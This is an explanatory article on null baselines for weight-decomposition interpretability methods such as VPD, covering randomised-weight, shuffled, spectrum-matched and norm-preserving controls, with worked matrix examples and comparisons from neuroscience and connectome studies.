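# Null baselines for weight-decomposition experiments in neural networks

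## Weight decomposition and the need for a baseline

A neural network turns an input into an output by repeatedly multiplying it by large tables of numbers called weights, with a simple nonlinear function between multiplications. Training sets the weights, and a person who looks at them learns almost nothing about what the network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, therefore use weight decomposition, which means splitting the weights into simpler parts and studying the parts one at a time.

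Researchers use a null baseline to check their results by running the same analysis on random weights that share chosen properties with the trained ones, such as overall size. The random weights contain nothing the network learned, so anything the method reports on them can arise without a learned mechanism. Weight decomposition needs this check because it returns parts for any weights, as a few examples with two-by-two matrices show.

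### Matrices, rank-one parts and random seeds

A weight matrix is a rectangular table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 0) into the output (2, 1), because 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and 1×1 + 2×0 = 1. The arithmetic is the same in a language model, though even a small model's matrices have hundreds of thousands of entries or more.

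A rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, is probably the simplest part to cut a matrix into. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 1) gives the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). This matrix computes a single number from the input, three times the first entry plus the second, and multiplies (1, 2) by it. For the input (1, 0), the number is 3 and the output is (3, 6).

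The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices whose directions are at right angles to each other. Each has a singular value, which measures how much the matrix stretches inputs along that direction, and the list of these values is the matrix's spectrum. The matrix W, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), has singular values 3 and 1. It is the sum of a matrix with 1.5 in every entry and a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). W stretches the input (1, 1) to three times its length, giving (3, 3), and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) name the SVD as the early form of weight decomposition, in which researchers tried to interpret the singular directions of trained matrices.

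A matrix of random numbers also has an SVD, so being able to split W this way is not a finding. W can also be split in other ways, for example into the sum of three rank-one matrices: one with a 1 in every entry, one with a single 1 at the top left, and one with a single 1 at the bottom right. As Cao and colleagues point out, the weights alone do not determine which of the many possible splits matches what the network does.

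A random seed is the starting number of a random number generator, and it determines everything the generator produces. A toy generator might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Seed 7 then gives 6, 1, 8, 11, and seed 2 gives 13, 4, 7, 6. Real generators are much better, but they too give a new set of random weights for a new seed, and anyone who knows the seed can reproduce that set.

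### How parameter decomposition picks its parts

A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so a method needs a rule for choosing one. The SVD's rule is geometric and ignores the network's inputs. Parameter decomposition uses the network's behaviour by training the parts so that only a few matter on any one input. This assumes that a network contains many separate mechanisms and uses few of them at a time.

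*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part in APD is as large as the whole network, and the method uses gradients to identify the parts that matter most on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, which takes less compute. It uses rank-one parts and removes parts at random to test whether they matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed an entire small language model with adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

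VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents, W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where each u is a column and each vᵀ is a row. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, as in the three-part split of W. The difference between W and the sum goes into a remainder. A penalty on the remainder's squared entries keeps it small, so the subcomponents add up almost exactly to W.

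Each subcomponent also gets a causal importance at each position in the text, a number g between 0 and 1. It is 0 if researchers can ablate the subcomponent there (shrink or delete it) without changing the network's output, and 1 if they cannot. In the three-part split of W, the part with its single 1 at the bottom right multiplies only the second input number. On the input (1, 0) that number is zero, so the part contributes nothing, and the output stays (2, 1) even if the part is halved or deleted. On that input, its importance is 0 and the other two parts each have importance 1.

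In a deep network, the importances are harder to read off because a later layer may cancel what an earlier one produced. VPD trains a second network to predict the importances from the target network's internal activations. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, this second network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the target language model.

Training then tests the predictions by ablation. Every subcomponent gets multiplied by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r lies between 0 and 1. With g = 1 the mask is 1 whatever r is. With g = 0 it can be anything from 0 to 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5 it is 0.6. The masked network has to give nearly the same output as the original, and VPD chooses r in two ways:

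- At random, which covers typical combinations of ablations.
- Adversarially, by gradient ascent on the error, which pushes the masks towards the combinations that damage the output most. Random draws would rarely hit these.

The test demands this much because a weaker one is easy to cheat. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition with one part for every training example, each built to give the right output on its own example and marked as unimportant on all others. Only one part is active at a time, and the reconstruction is perfect. But the decomposition is, in their words, "a giant lookup table", and it can be built without looking inside the network. It fails when the masks partly switch on parts marked as unimportant, because those parts interfere with the output.

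Two penalties keep the helper from setting every importance to 1. The first applies to every importance above zero. The second adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that are active often, which pushes VPD to separate two unrelated jobs that happen to share a rank-one matrix. Before weighting, this second penalty is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, for a subcomponent that is fully active at eight positions. For two subcomponents, each fully active at four positions, the penalties total 8 × log₂ 5, or about 19.

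### What VPD reported on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on a subset of the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed 24 of its weight matrices, six per layer, and left out the tables that convert text to numbers and back. They started with 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were alive at the end, meaning that their average importance exceeded one in a million. On average, 205 subcomponents were active at each position in the text, about 2% of the alive subcomponents.

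In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* still listed this as the largest model decomposed over its full training data. Cao and colleagues have since applied a related method of their own to a model with 8 billion parameters, but only one matrix at a time.

Reconstruction quality depends on which subcomponents stay on. The loss below measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss of 2.71 is about what a model would get by guessing among 15 equally likely tokens. The last column gives the share of the original training compute that the target model had used when it reached the same loss.

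| Subcomponents switched on | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced (the target model itself) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The loss of 2.72 comes from running all the subcomponents at once. With only the 205 or so per position that have nonzero importance, the loss is 2.94, so the 2.72 is not evidence that 205 subcomponents per position nearly reproduce the model.

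Adversarial masks do more damage. After 20 steps of optimisation, the masked model's predictions differ from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are identical). After 320 steps, the divergence is 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an unrestricted adversary could combine tiny, harmless contributions from many unused parts into a large error. However, they say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

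### The same numbers for weights that learned nothing

The reported numbers mean little without some idea of what VPD would produce if the 24 matrices were replaced with random ones.

The 2.72 shows that the subcomponents add up to the weights, but not that they are mechanisms. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, so a decomposition of random weights could match its target just as closely.

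The count of 205 active subcomponents is more interesting and harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend comparing the number of active subcomponents with the rank of the matrices, which is roughly the number of parts an SVD would need. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, and 205 active subcomponents average fewer than nine per matrix, which is very sparse by this measure. However, the rank is the number of parts a matrix could need for arbitrary inputs, and a network's inputs are not arbitrary. For example, if any two-by-two matrix is split into its two columns and receives only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), one of the two parts is always idle, whatever the four numbers in the matrix are, so all of the sparsity comes from the inputs. How much of the sparsity in a language model comes from its inputs has to be measured, and comparing the count with the rank doesn't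 measure it.

The fitting procedure may contribute too. A helper network with 540 million parameters is trained to find subcomponents it can mark as unimportant, and each one it marks lowers the penalties. Bushnaq and colleagues list the strength of the main penalty among the most sensitive settings. The reconstruction collapses if it is too high, and too many subcomponents are active at once if it is too low. So the figure of 205 partly reflects the penalty strength the researchers chose.

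It is unclear whether random weights would raise or lower the count of active subcomponents. They might need far more because they contain no specialised mechanisms to separate. They might instead need fewer, because if a randomised network gives nearly the same output on every input, VPD can ablate almost everything while barely changing the output.

Other findings also need a baseline. The four layers have 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 living subcomponents. The second layer's low count may mean that it does less than the others, or any network of this shape might show a dip there. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (on a slightly different definition of "alive"). They take this as evidence that VPD does not split one mechanism into many narrow ones. It is decent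 evidence for that, but it doesn't show whether the count would be equally flat on random weights under the same penalties.

VPD's adversarial masks exclude some fake decompositions, including the lookup table, but they test only whether the parts are faithful to the weights. A random network also has weights, and a decomposition could be perfectly faithful to the function they compute without containing anything learned. The toy networks in the earlier papers leave the same gap. The methods recovered mechanisms that the researchers knew in advance, which is good evidence that the methods find structure where it exists, but these experiments don't show what the methods return when there is none.

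Bushnaq and colleagues use random baselines for some side measurements. In one, they compared the subcomponents found by two VPD runs with different seeds. The best-matching columns from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 (1 means the same direction), against 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. This baseline randomises the decomposition but not the language model. It shows that training the decomposition brings the two runs closer together than chance would, but two runs on a randomised language model might converge as well.

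### The dead salmon

A famous neuroscience study applied a standard analysis to a subject with nothing to find. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. For each voxel (a small cube of the image), they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest. The difference was significant in 16 of 8,064 voxels, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

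The number of tests explains this result. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests on pure noise give about eight false alarms on average, and neighbouring voxels share noise, so the false alarms tend to clump into something that looks like a brain region. Once Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Such corrections were well known at the time. In the journal version, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of the 260 relevant studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had used one, while about a quarter had not.

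*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson of the dead salmon brain-scan study to neural networks, and warns that the problem is often harder there. Correcting for multiple tests was enough to remove the salmon's apparent brain activity. In a neural network, an effect can be far too large to be due to chance and still be no larger than in a randomised network.

One of the paper's experiments shows this with probing, a related method that uses a network's internal activations instead of decomposing its weights. A probe is a simple classifier, trained here to tell from the activations of the language model BERT whether a film review is positive or negative. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish its accuracy at any layer from that of probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. In a second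 experiment, on parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the randomised copies. Much of the information was already present in the numbers that represent each input token, and random layers passed it on.

Doing better than chance is a different standard from doing better than a randomised network, and weight decomposition results are often reported with only the first comparison. In a common test of interpretability, a judge sees four text examples on which a part is active and one on which it is not, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing gives 20%. Cao and colleagues found that VPD scored exactly 20% on a matrix from the model Gemma-2-2B, against 62% for their own method. They have an interest in the outcome and the result covers only one matrix, but a score equal to guessing is a poor result even without a further baseline. The 62% is harder to interpret,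 because parts fitted to random weights might also respond to recognisable kinds of text.

### Terms for the comparison

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* borrows its terms for such comparisons from statistics. A null model is a randomised network that keeps stated properties of the trained one and destroys the rest. For VPD, it might keep the architecture and the overall size of each of the 24 matrices but replace every entry with a random number. A null draw is one such network generated from one random seed, so seeds 2 and 7 give different sets of 28 million weights.

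The test statistic is a single number that researchers compute in the same way on the trained network and on every null draw. An obvious candidate is L0, the average number of parts counted as active on one input position, which was 205 for VPD. The penalties can push L0 up or down, so the comparison has to hold the reconstruction error fixed, or at least report it alongside L0. That error has to be the distance from each network's own output, because a randomised network cannot predict text. Even uniform guessing over this model's vocabulary of 50,277 tokens has a loss of about 10.8. Each null draw also needs its own decomposition from scratch, which took 400,000 training steps for VPD. The amount of computation may be one reason why such comparisons are rare.

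The null distribution is the spread of the test statistic over many null draws, and it provides a scale for judging a value like 205. Suppose that 100 null draws gave L0 values between 190 and 230 at the same reconstruction error (these figures are invented). Then VPD would give a value like 205 for a network of this shape whether or not it had learned anything. If the null values instead fell between 2,000 and 2,400, the trained network would be using about a tenth as many parts as its randomised counterparts, which would be evidence of an effect of training. The same trained network could produce both results if they came from two null models that keep different properties of its weights.

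## What a null model keeps and what it randomises

A null model tests only the properties it randomises. A property that the null draws share with the trained network cannot explain a difference between them, and the comparison cannot show that this property is unusual.

The matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) makes this concrete. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is √10, and its singular values are 3 and 1. Any of these matrices could be a null draw for it:

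- Rows (1, −2) and (2, 1) keep the norm of √10, but both singular values are about 2.24.
- Rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) contain the same four numbers as W in a different order. The norm is still √10, but the singular values are about 3.16 and 0.
- Rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) keep the singular values 3 and 1, and therefore the norm, but stretch inputs along different directions.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether W's largest singular value, 3, is unusual. A null model that keeps the singular values can't answer this, because every draw from it also has a largest singular value of 3. Shuffling or resampling W's entries could answer the question.

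A null can also randomise too much. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, prompted a language model to describe an image classifier from its weights alone. After Ahmed shuffled the weights, the model's answer was less confident but still described the network as a classifier of natural images. Ahmed considers this weak evidence, because shuffling destroys the structure that any reader of the weights would need. A more revealing null reordered only the classifier's outputs, which kept all the learned structure. The language model still listed the classes in the dataset's usual order, and its interpretations of nine class pairs were all wrong. This suggests that it drew on a familiar dataset instead of tracing the weights, though the result comes from a single run.

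### When a null changes two things at once

The clearest treatment of this problem comes from reservoir networks, in which researchers fix the recurrent connections and train only a linear readout. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, used connectomes as the fixed part. A connectome is a map of which brain regions connect to each other and how strongly. Earlier studies had found that connectomes outperform randomly rewired versions of themselves, and had credited the brain's wiring. But rewiring a weighted network also changes which connection carries which weight, so the reported gap mixes two effects. Bertamini and colleagues separate them with an identity:

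(s(A) − μ)/σ = (s̄(A) − μ)/σ + (s(A) − s̄(A))/σ

- A is the real network, with its connections and their weights.
- s(A) is its score on a task, signed so that higher is better.
- μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the score over the null draws. Each draw rewires the connections and then places the original weights on them by some rule, which Bertamini and colleagues call ω.
- s̄(A) is the average score of the real wiring after the same rule ω has placed the weights on it. It has to be an average because a single placement is very noisy.

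The left side is the gap that studies usually report, in standard deviations. On the right, the first fraction measures the effect of wiring, because it compares real wiring with random wiring under the same weight rule. The second fraction measures the effect of weight placement, because it keeps the real wiring and changes only the weights. Adding and subtracting s̄(A) proves the equation.

For example, suppose the real network scores 0.80, while the null draws average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05 (invented figures). The reported gap is 2 standard deviations. If the real wiring averages 0.74 with weights placed by the null's rule, wiring accounts for 0.8 standard deviations of the gap and weight placement for the other 1.2.

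A null isolates wiring only if the weight-placement term is zero. Bertamini and colleagues checked three popular nulls on 200 adult connectomes, and none of them met this condition:

- The degree-preserving null keeps the number of connections each region has and shuffles the weights over the new connections. Weight placement made up 28% of the reported gap, which fell from 0.98 to 0.70 standard deviations.
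- The annealed null also searches for a placement that nearly preserves each region's total weight. Individual weights still move, and placement made up 56% of the gap.
- The rank-matched null puts the largest weights on connections between the strongest regions. Placement made up 75% of the gap.

Another problem with the rank-matched null is that networks rescaled to the same leading eigenvalue can still have different Frobenius norms. Reservoir researchers usually rescale every network to the same leading eigenvalue, λ, which largely determines whether activity grows or dies out. Rescaling A to a target ρ changes its Frobenius norm from ‖A‖ to ρ‖A‖/λ(A), which depends on the network's original norm and eigenvalue.

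A network with two connections of weight 1 has a norm of 2 whether or not the connections share a node. Its leading eigenvalue is 1 if they join separate pairs of nodes and √2 if they share a node. Rescaling both networks to a leading eigenvalue of 1 leaves the first network's norm at 2 but reduces the second's to about 1.41. The rank-matched null similarly concentrates weight on hubs, so rescaling weakens its networks for reasons unrelated to their wiring.

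Weight placement can also hide an effect. On a memory task, five adult connectomes scored 2.76 standard deviations worse than their degree-preserving nulls. When the connectomes and nulls used the same weight rule, the connectomes scored 0.30 standard deviations better. Bertamini and colleagues trust this memory score less than their main one, but it shows that the bias can go either way.

All of these figures come from reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights are untrained, and they change with settings such as ρ. They don't show how a gap would divide in a decomposed language model. But the identity is just arithmetic, so the same method works for any null that changes two things. Suppose a trained network has an L0 of 205, spectrum-matched nulls average 400 and norm-preserving nulls average 1,000, all at equal reconstruction error (these numbers are also invented). The gap between the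 trained network and the norm-preserving nulls is 795. The spectrum accounts for 600 of it, and the other 195 depends on the singular vectors.

Different findings about one network may also need different nulls. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared an insect larva's connectome with random Gaussian networks, networks matched on degree and weights, and networks that also kept the cell-class architecture. It concluded that degree and weight govern the network's overall response, while the routing of inputs depends on the exact wiring.

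### Nulls for a trained neural network

Interpretability researchers have randomised weights as a check since at least 2018, when Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of image classifiers all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time, and checked whether saliency maps (heat maps of the pixels that matter to a prediction) changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several other options and recommends that researchers report which one they chose. The main options are below.

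| Null | Keeps | Destroys | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network at initialisation | Architecture and starting weights | Everything training changed, including norms | Did training as a whole produce the result? |
| Norm-preserving resampling | Overall size of each weight tensor | Individual values, spectrum and directions | Does the result need more than weights of the trained size? |
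| Shuffled entries | The exact values in each matrix | Their positions | Does it matter where the values sit? |
| Spectrum-matched matrices | Singular values, and so the norm | Singular vectors | Do the trained directions matter? |
| One block re-initialised | All other trained weights | What that block learned | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Trained embeddings kept | The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | Everything learned between them | How much was already in the embeddings? |
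| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned up to that step | Later learning | When in training did the result appear? |
| Shuffled labels | Architecture, inputs and training procedure | The link between inputs and labels | Does the result need the real task? |

Training usually changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and using the network at initialisation as the null removes both changes. A gap between a trained network and its initialisation could therefore be partly a difference in scale. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible example with sparse autoencoders, a related method that splits a network's activations, not its weights, into sparsely active parts called latents. On several measures, networks resampled to match the trained norms were closer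 to the trained network than its own initialisation was. Heap and colleagues suspect that the difference in norms is the reason.

Re-initialising a single block can mean restoring the exact random values it had before training or drawing new ones from the same distribution. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) did both to individual layers. The two versions have nearly the same norm but can behave very differently. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) tried both on 100 small networks that classified handwritten digits with an average accuracy of 96.8%. Restoring the fourth layer's original values lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while drawing new values lowered it by 87, to chance level. Presumably the other layers had adapted to the original random values during training, so restoring those values preserves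 a fit between layers that a fresh draw destroys.

In Pythia-1B, a language model that originally predicted the next token with 47.7% accuracy, the two kinds of reset led to average accuracies within about one point of each other for each of four layer types. Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar in image networks with skip connections, which carry a block's input past it unchanged. They suggest that this unchanged input may outweigh what the block adds.

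Keeping the trained embeddings in a null model separates what the rest of the network contributes from what the embeddings already contain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m as it processed their names. The probes reached an R² of about 0.45 on the embeddings alone (0 means no better than predicting the average, and 1 means perfect). In 100 copies with trained embeddings and random blocks, the R² was still about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained network did clearly better than these copies in its final layers, but only that improvement can be attributed to its trained blocks.

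The trained network and its nulls usually receive the same inputs, and the choice of inputs can also determine the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of Adebayo and colleagues' tests depend on the data. Guided backpropagation, a saliency method known for failing the original tests, passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The result of a single comparison with a null therefore applies to a method on a particular dataset.

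### Transformations that leave the function unchanged

Some changes to the weights look like randomisation but remove nothing the network learned. Suppose W is the output layer of a classifier with two hidden neurons. When the neurons have the values (1, 0), the outputs are (2, 1), so the classifier predicts the first class. If we swap the two neurons, so that their values become (0, 1), and swap W's columns to match, the new matrix has rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), but the outputs are still (2, 1).

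The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) formally defines such a symmetry as a transformation g of the weights θ that satisfies f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all θ and every input x, where f is the network's function. Another example is rescaling, which *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes alongside reordering. Rescaling works for activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If a neuron has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, an input of 1 produces 3 × 2 = 6. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives the same output, 30 × 0.2 = 6.

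These transformations are useful as invariance checks, which test whether a result stays the same when only the description of the network changes. A null instead tests whether the result disappears when the learned structure is removed. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which tested how well the model Claude can read networks from their weights, used the two separately. It used untrained networks to see whether Claude would name a task when the network had learned none, and reordered networks to see whether Claude's answers stayed the same.

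In weight decomposition, reordering the neurons only reorders the entries in the subcomponents' columns and rows, so L0 should stay the same apart from variation between fitting runs. A researcher who used reordered copies as nulls would find that they had a similar L0 to the trained network, and might wrongly conclude that the network had learned nothing.

Rescaling is a harder check to pass. Mason-Williams and colleagues show that, in a two-layer ReLU network, rescaling can make either layer's Frobenius norm arbitrarily large or small without changing the network's function. If rescaling made a layer's weights ten times larger, a penalty on squared entries, like the one VPD places on its remainder, would be a hundred times larger for the same relative error. The decomposition could therefore change even though the function had not.

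Reordering does produce a null if it is inconsistent. In the example above, swapping W's columns without swapping the neurons changes the outputs from (2, 1) to (1, 2), so the other class wins. In *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) prove that reordering only the output layer's columns preserves that layer's entries, norm and singular values, and leaves every other layer unchanged. It can still change the function a great deal. In each of 24 tiny classifiers, it changed the predictions on at least 10 of 16 test inputs, though Kumar and Najan had selected orderings that change the function. Some orderings do not, for example when the swapped neurons are duplicates.

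This null reorders the columns of the output matrix, which randomises the match between the output layer and the neurons that feed it. It cannot test an analysis that uses only the output matrix. Reordering the columns leaves the singular values and output directions of the SVD unchanged and reorders the entries of its input directions. A statistic that ignores column order has the same value on the original and reordered matrices.

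### Networks that learned from random labels

Shuffling the labels before training is different from randomising the weights, because a network trained on random labels still learns. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on 20,000 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images. In some settings it learned the new images faster than a network starting from scratch, even after they rescaled its weights to their initial norms. They trace part of the benefit to the first layer, whose weights line up with the principal components of the images, the directions in which the images vary most. With a different initialisation scale and number of random classes, the earlier training made the network learn the new images more slowly.

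If a decomposition finds the same parts in a network trained on real labels and in one trained on shuffled labels, those parts do not require the real labels, but training may still have produced them. Only a comparison with random weights could show whether the parts need training at all. A comparison with a partly trained checkpoint could not show this, because the checkpoint also contains learned structure.

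How the labels are shuffled also matters. *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision* (2026) trained three copies of a network from the same starting weights. One copy received correct labels, another a single fixed shuffle, and the third a new shuffle on every pass through the data. All three had the same number of examples per class. The fixed shuffle is the better comparison for a result that might come from memorisation, because a network may be able to memorise fixed labels but not labels that keep changing.

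Language models have no equally clean version, because the label at each position is the next token of the text, so shuffling the text would change the inputs too.

### One result against two nulls

Heap and colleagues also provide an example of a result that passes one null and fails another. They had a language model write an explanation of what activates each latent, and scored the explanation by how well it helped a model recognise the tokens on which the latent was active. They compared the scores for the trained Pythia-6.9b with two kinds of control:

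- One kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding of every token with fresh random noise each time the token appeared. The explanations scored close to chance, far below those for the trained model on normal text.
- The other kept normal text as input but randomised the weights. Its scores overlapped with those of the trained model.

The noise control randomises the inputs, so it shows only that the scores depend on tokens having consistent embeddings. A researcher who ran only this control might conclude that the latents reveal what the model learned, which it does not test. Randomising the weights does test whether the scores depend on learning, and on this model they barely did. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in smaller models such as Pythia-70m, so even with the right null, a result may not carry over from one model to another.

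## Resampling weights while keeping their norm

Random weights can differ from trained ones in overall size. If the weights that write a layer's output are halved, the layer adds half as much to the rest of the network, and a method that deletes parts and measures the change in output will probably count fewer of them as important. Norm-preserving resampling removes this difference by replacing each weight tensor (a table of weights with any number of dimensions, such as a matrix) with random values that have the same Frobenius norm.

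### The procedure

1. List every tensor in the trained network, and decide for each one whether the null will resample it, keep its trained values or reset it to a constant.
2. Choose the groups of weights whose norms the null will match, such as whole matrices or single attention heads, and record the norm of each group.
3. Pick a seed for this draw, and derive a separate stream of random numbers from it for each tensor.
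4. Fill each group with new values, using one of the three versions below.
5. Put the new values into a copy of the network, leave the rest of the copy alone, and check its norms against the recorded ones.
6. Decompose the copy from scratch and compute the test statistic.
7. Go back to step 3 with a new seed until there are enough draws.

Step 3 uses a separate random stream for each tensor because restarting the generator from the same seed would give all tensors of the same shape identical values. An attention layer uses a query matrix and a key matrix to score how strongly each position in the text should read from the others, and these two matrices often have the same shape. If they are also identical, a position's score with itself can never be negative, and each position tends to read from itself. A decomposition of the network would then partly describe this effect of the seeding error.

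### Three ways to draw the new values

- Version (a) draws every entry from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and variance of the trained tensor's entries.
- Version (b) draws a tensor G of Gaussian noise with mean zero and rescales it to exactly the trained norm: W′ = G·‖W‖/‖G‖.
- Version (c) puts the trained entries in a random order.

For example, the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (1, −2) has entries with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.58, and its norm is √10, or about 3.16. Suppose the generator returns the standard Gaussian values 0.5, −1.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

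| Version | New rows | Norm |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Multiply by 1.58 | (0.79, −1.90) and (0.47, 0.63) | 2.20 |
| (b) Rescale to the trained norm | (1.14, −2.72) and (0.68, 0.91) | 3.16 |
| (c) Reorder the trained entries | (−2, 2) and (1, −1) | 3.16 |

Version (a) missed the trained norm by 30% because it matches the squared norm only on average. A tensor with N entries, mean μ and variance s² has a squared norm of N(μ² + s²). Each new entry has an expected square of μ² + s², so the expected squared norm of the new tensor is the same. The two are equal only if s² is the sum of squared deviations divided by N. Some software divides by N − 1 by default, which would make the typical norm in this example about 15% too large. With millions of entries, the choice makes almost no difference.

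Version (b) is the easiest to interpret because it keeps only the norm of the trained values. Gaussian noise favours no direction, so the rescaled tensor is equally likely to be any tensor with that norm. Version (c) keeps every trained value, including any unusually large ones, and randomises only their positions.

Versions (a) and (c) also keep the mean, which matters more than its size suggests. Suppose a 768×3072 matrix has entries with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The mean accounts for only 0.25% of the squared norm. But every draw from version (a) contains the same constant matrix, with 0.001 in each entry, which stretches one direction by a factor of about 1.5. The noise alone stretches any direction by at most about 1.7. A decomposition could therefore find a similar part in every draw because of the trained mean.

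Heap and colleagues used version (a) on the Pythia models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) scored the interpretability of the singular vectors of trained matrices and used version (c).

A shuffle can also leave too much of the learned structure in place. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) shuffled the weights of image classifiers after 500 or 2,000 training steps, then trained the networks further from there. Networks whose weights were shuffled within each layer did no better than networks trained from their original initialisation. When weights were shuffled only among those of the same sign, the results were slightly better at step 500 and substantially better at step 2,000. The experiment tested how well networks train, not a decomposition, but it suggests that the signs hold some of what a network has learned. A shuffle that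 keeps the signs in place is therefore a different null from version (c), even though both preserve the norm and the set of weight values.

### How much the norm varies between draws

The 30% error in the example comes from having only four entries. In a large matrix, the random errors in the individual entries almost cancel.

Suppose version (a) draws the entries of an m × n matrix with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each squared entry has a mean of σ² and a standard deviation of √2·σ². The squared norm is the sum of mn of these squares, so it has a mean of mnσ² and a standard deviation of √(2mn)·σ². Its relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is √(2/(mn)). Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the relative spread of the norm is about 1/√(2mn).

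The MLP matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed each have 768 × 3072 = 2,359,296 entries. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. If the entries had a standard deviation of 0.02, the norm would be about 0.02 × √2,359,296, or 30.7. In version (a), the norm would vary between draws with a standard deviation of 0.014, or about 0.05%.

| Group of weights | Entries | Relative spread of the norm |
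|---|---|---|
| A 768×3072 matrix | 2,359,296 | 0.05% |
| One attention head's 768×128 block | 98,304 | 0.23% |
| One column with 768 entries | 768 | 2.6% |
| One 3×3 convolution filter with a single input channel | 9 | 24% |
| A 2×2 matrix | 4 | 35% |

For whole matrices in a language model, versions (a) and (b) are practically interchangeable if the mean is close to zero. Version (b) is still a sensible default because rescaling takes negligible compute. For single columns and small filters, exact rescaling is necessary.

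### Why the initial checkpoint is a poor substitute

A published initial checkpoint can be used directly as a null baseline, but training can change the weight norms by far more than 0.05%, and by different amounts in different tensors.

*Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) tracked the parameter norm of the language model T5-base across 104 checkpoints. The norm grew roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, and it grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones.

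The pattern is more complicated in newer models. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens and tracked its weight norms throughout. All the weights started from the same distribution, with a stated standard deviation of 0.02. The norms of the query and key matrices stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens. The norms of the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, kept growing to the end, and grew most in later layers. The norm of the output matrix, which turns the final activations into token scores, peaked near 100 billion tokens and then shrank.

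*Diffract* (2026) also found that the norms of weight matrices peaked at around 100 billion tokens of pretraining. A partly trained checkpoint can therefore have larger norms than the finished model, and an initial checkpoint may have smaller ones.

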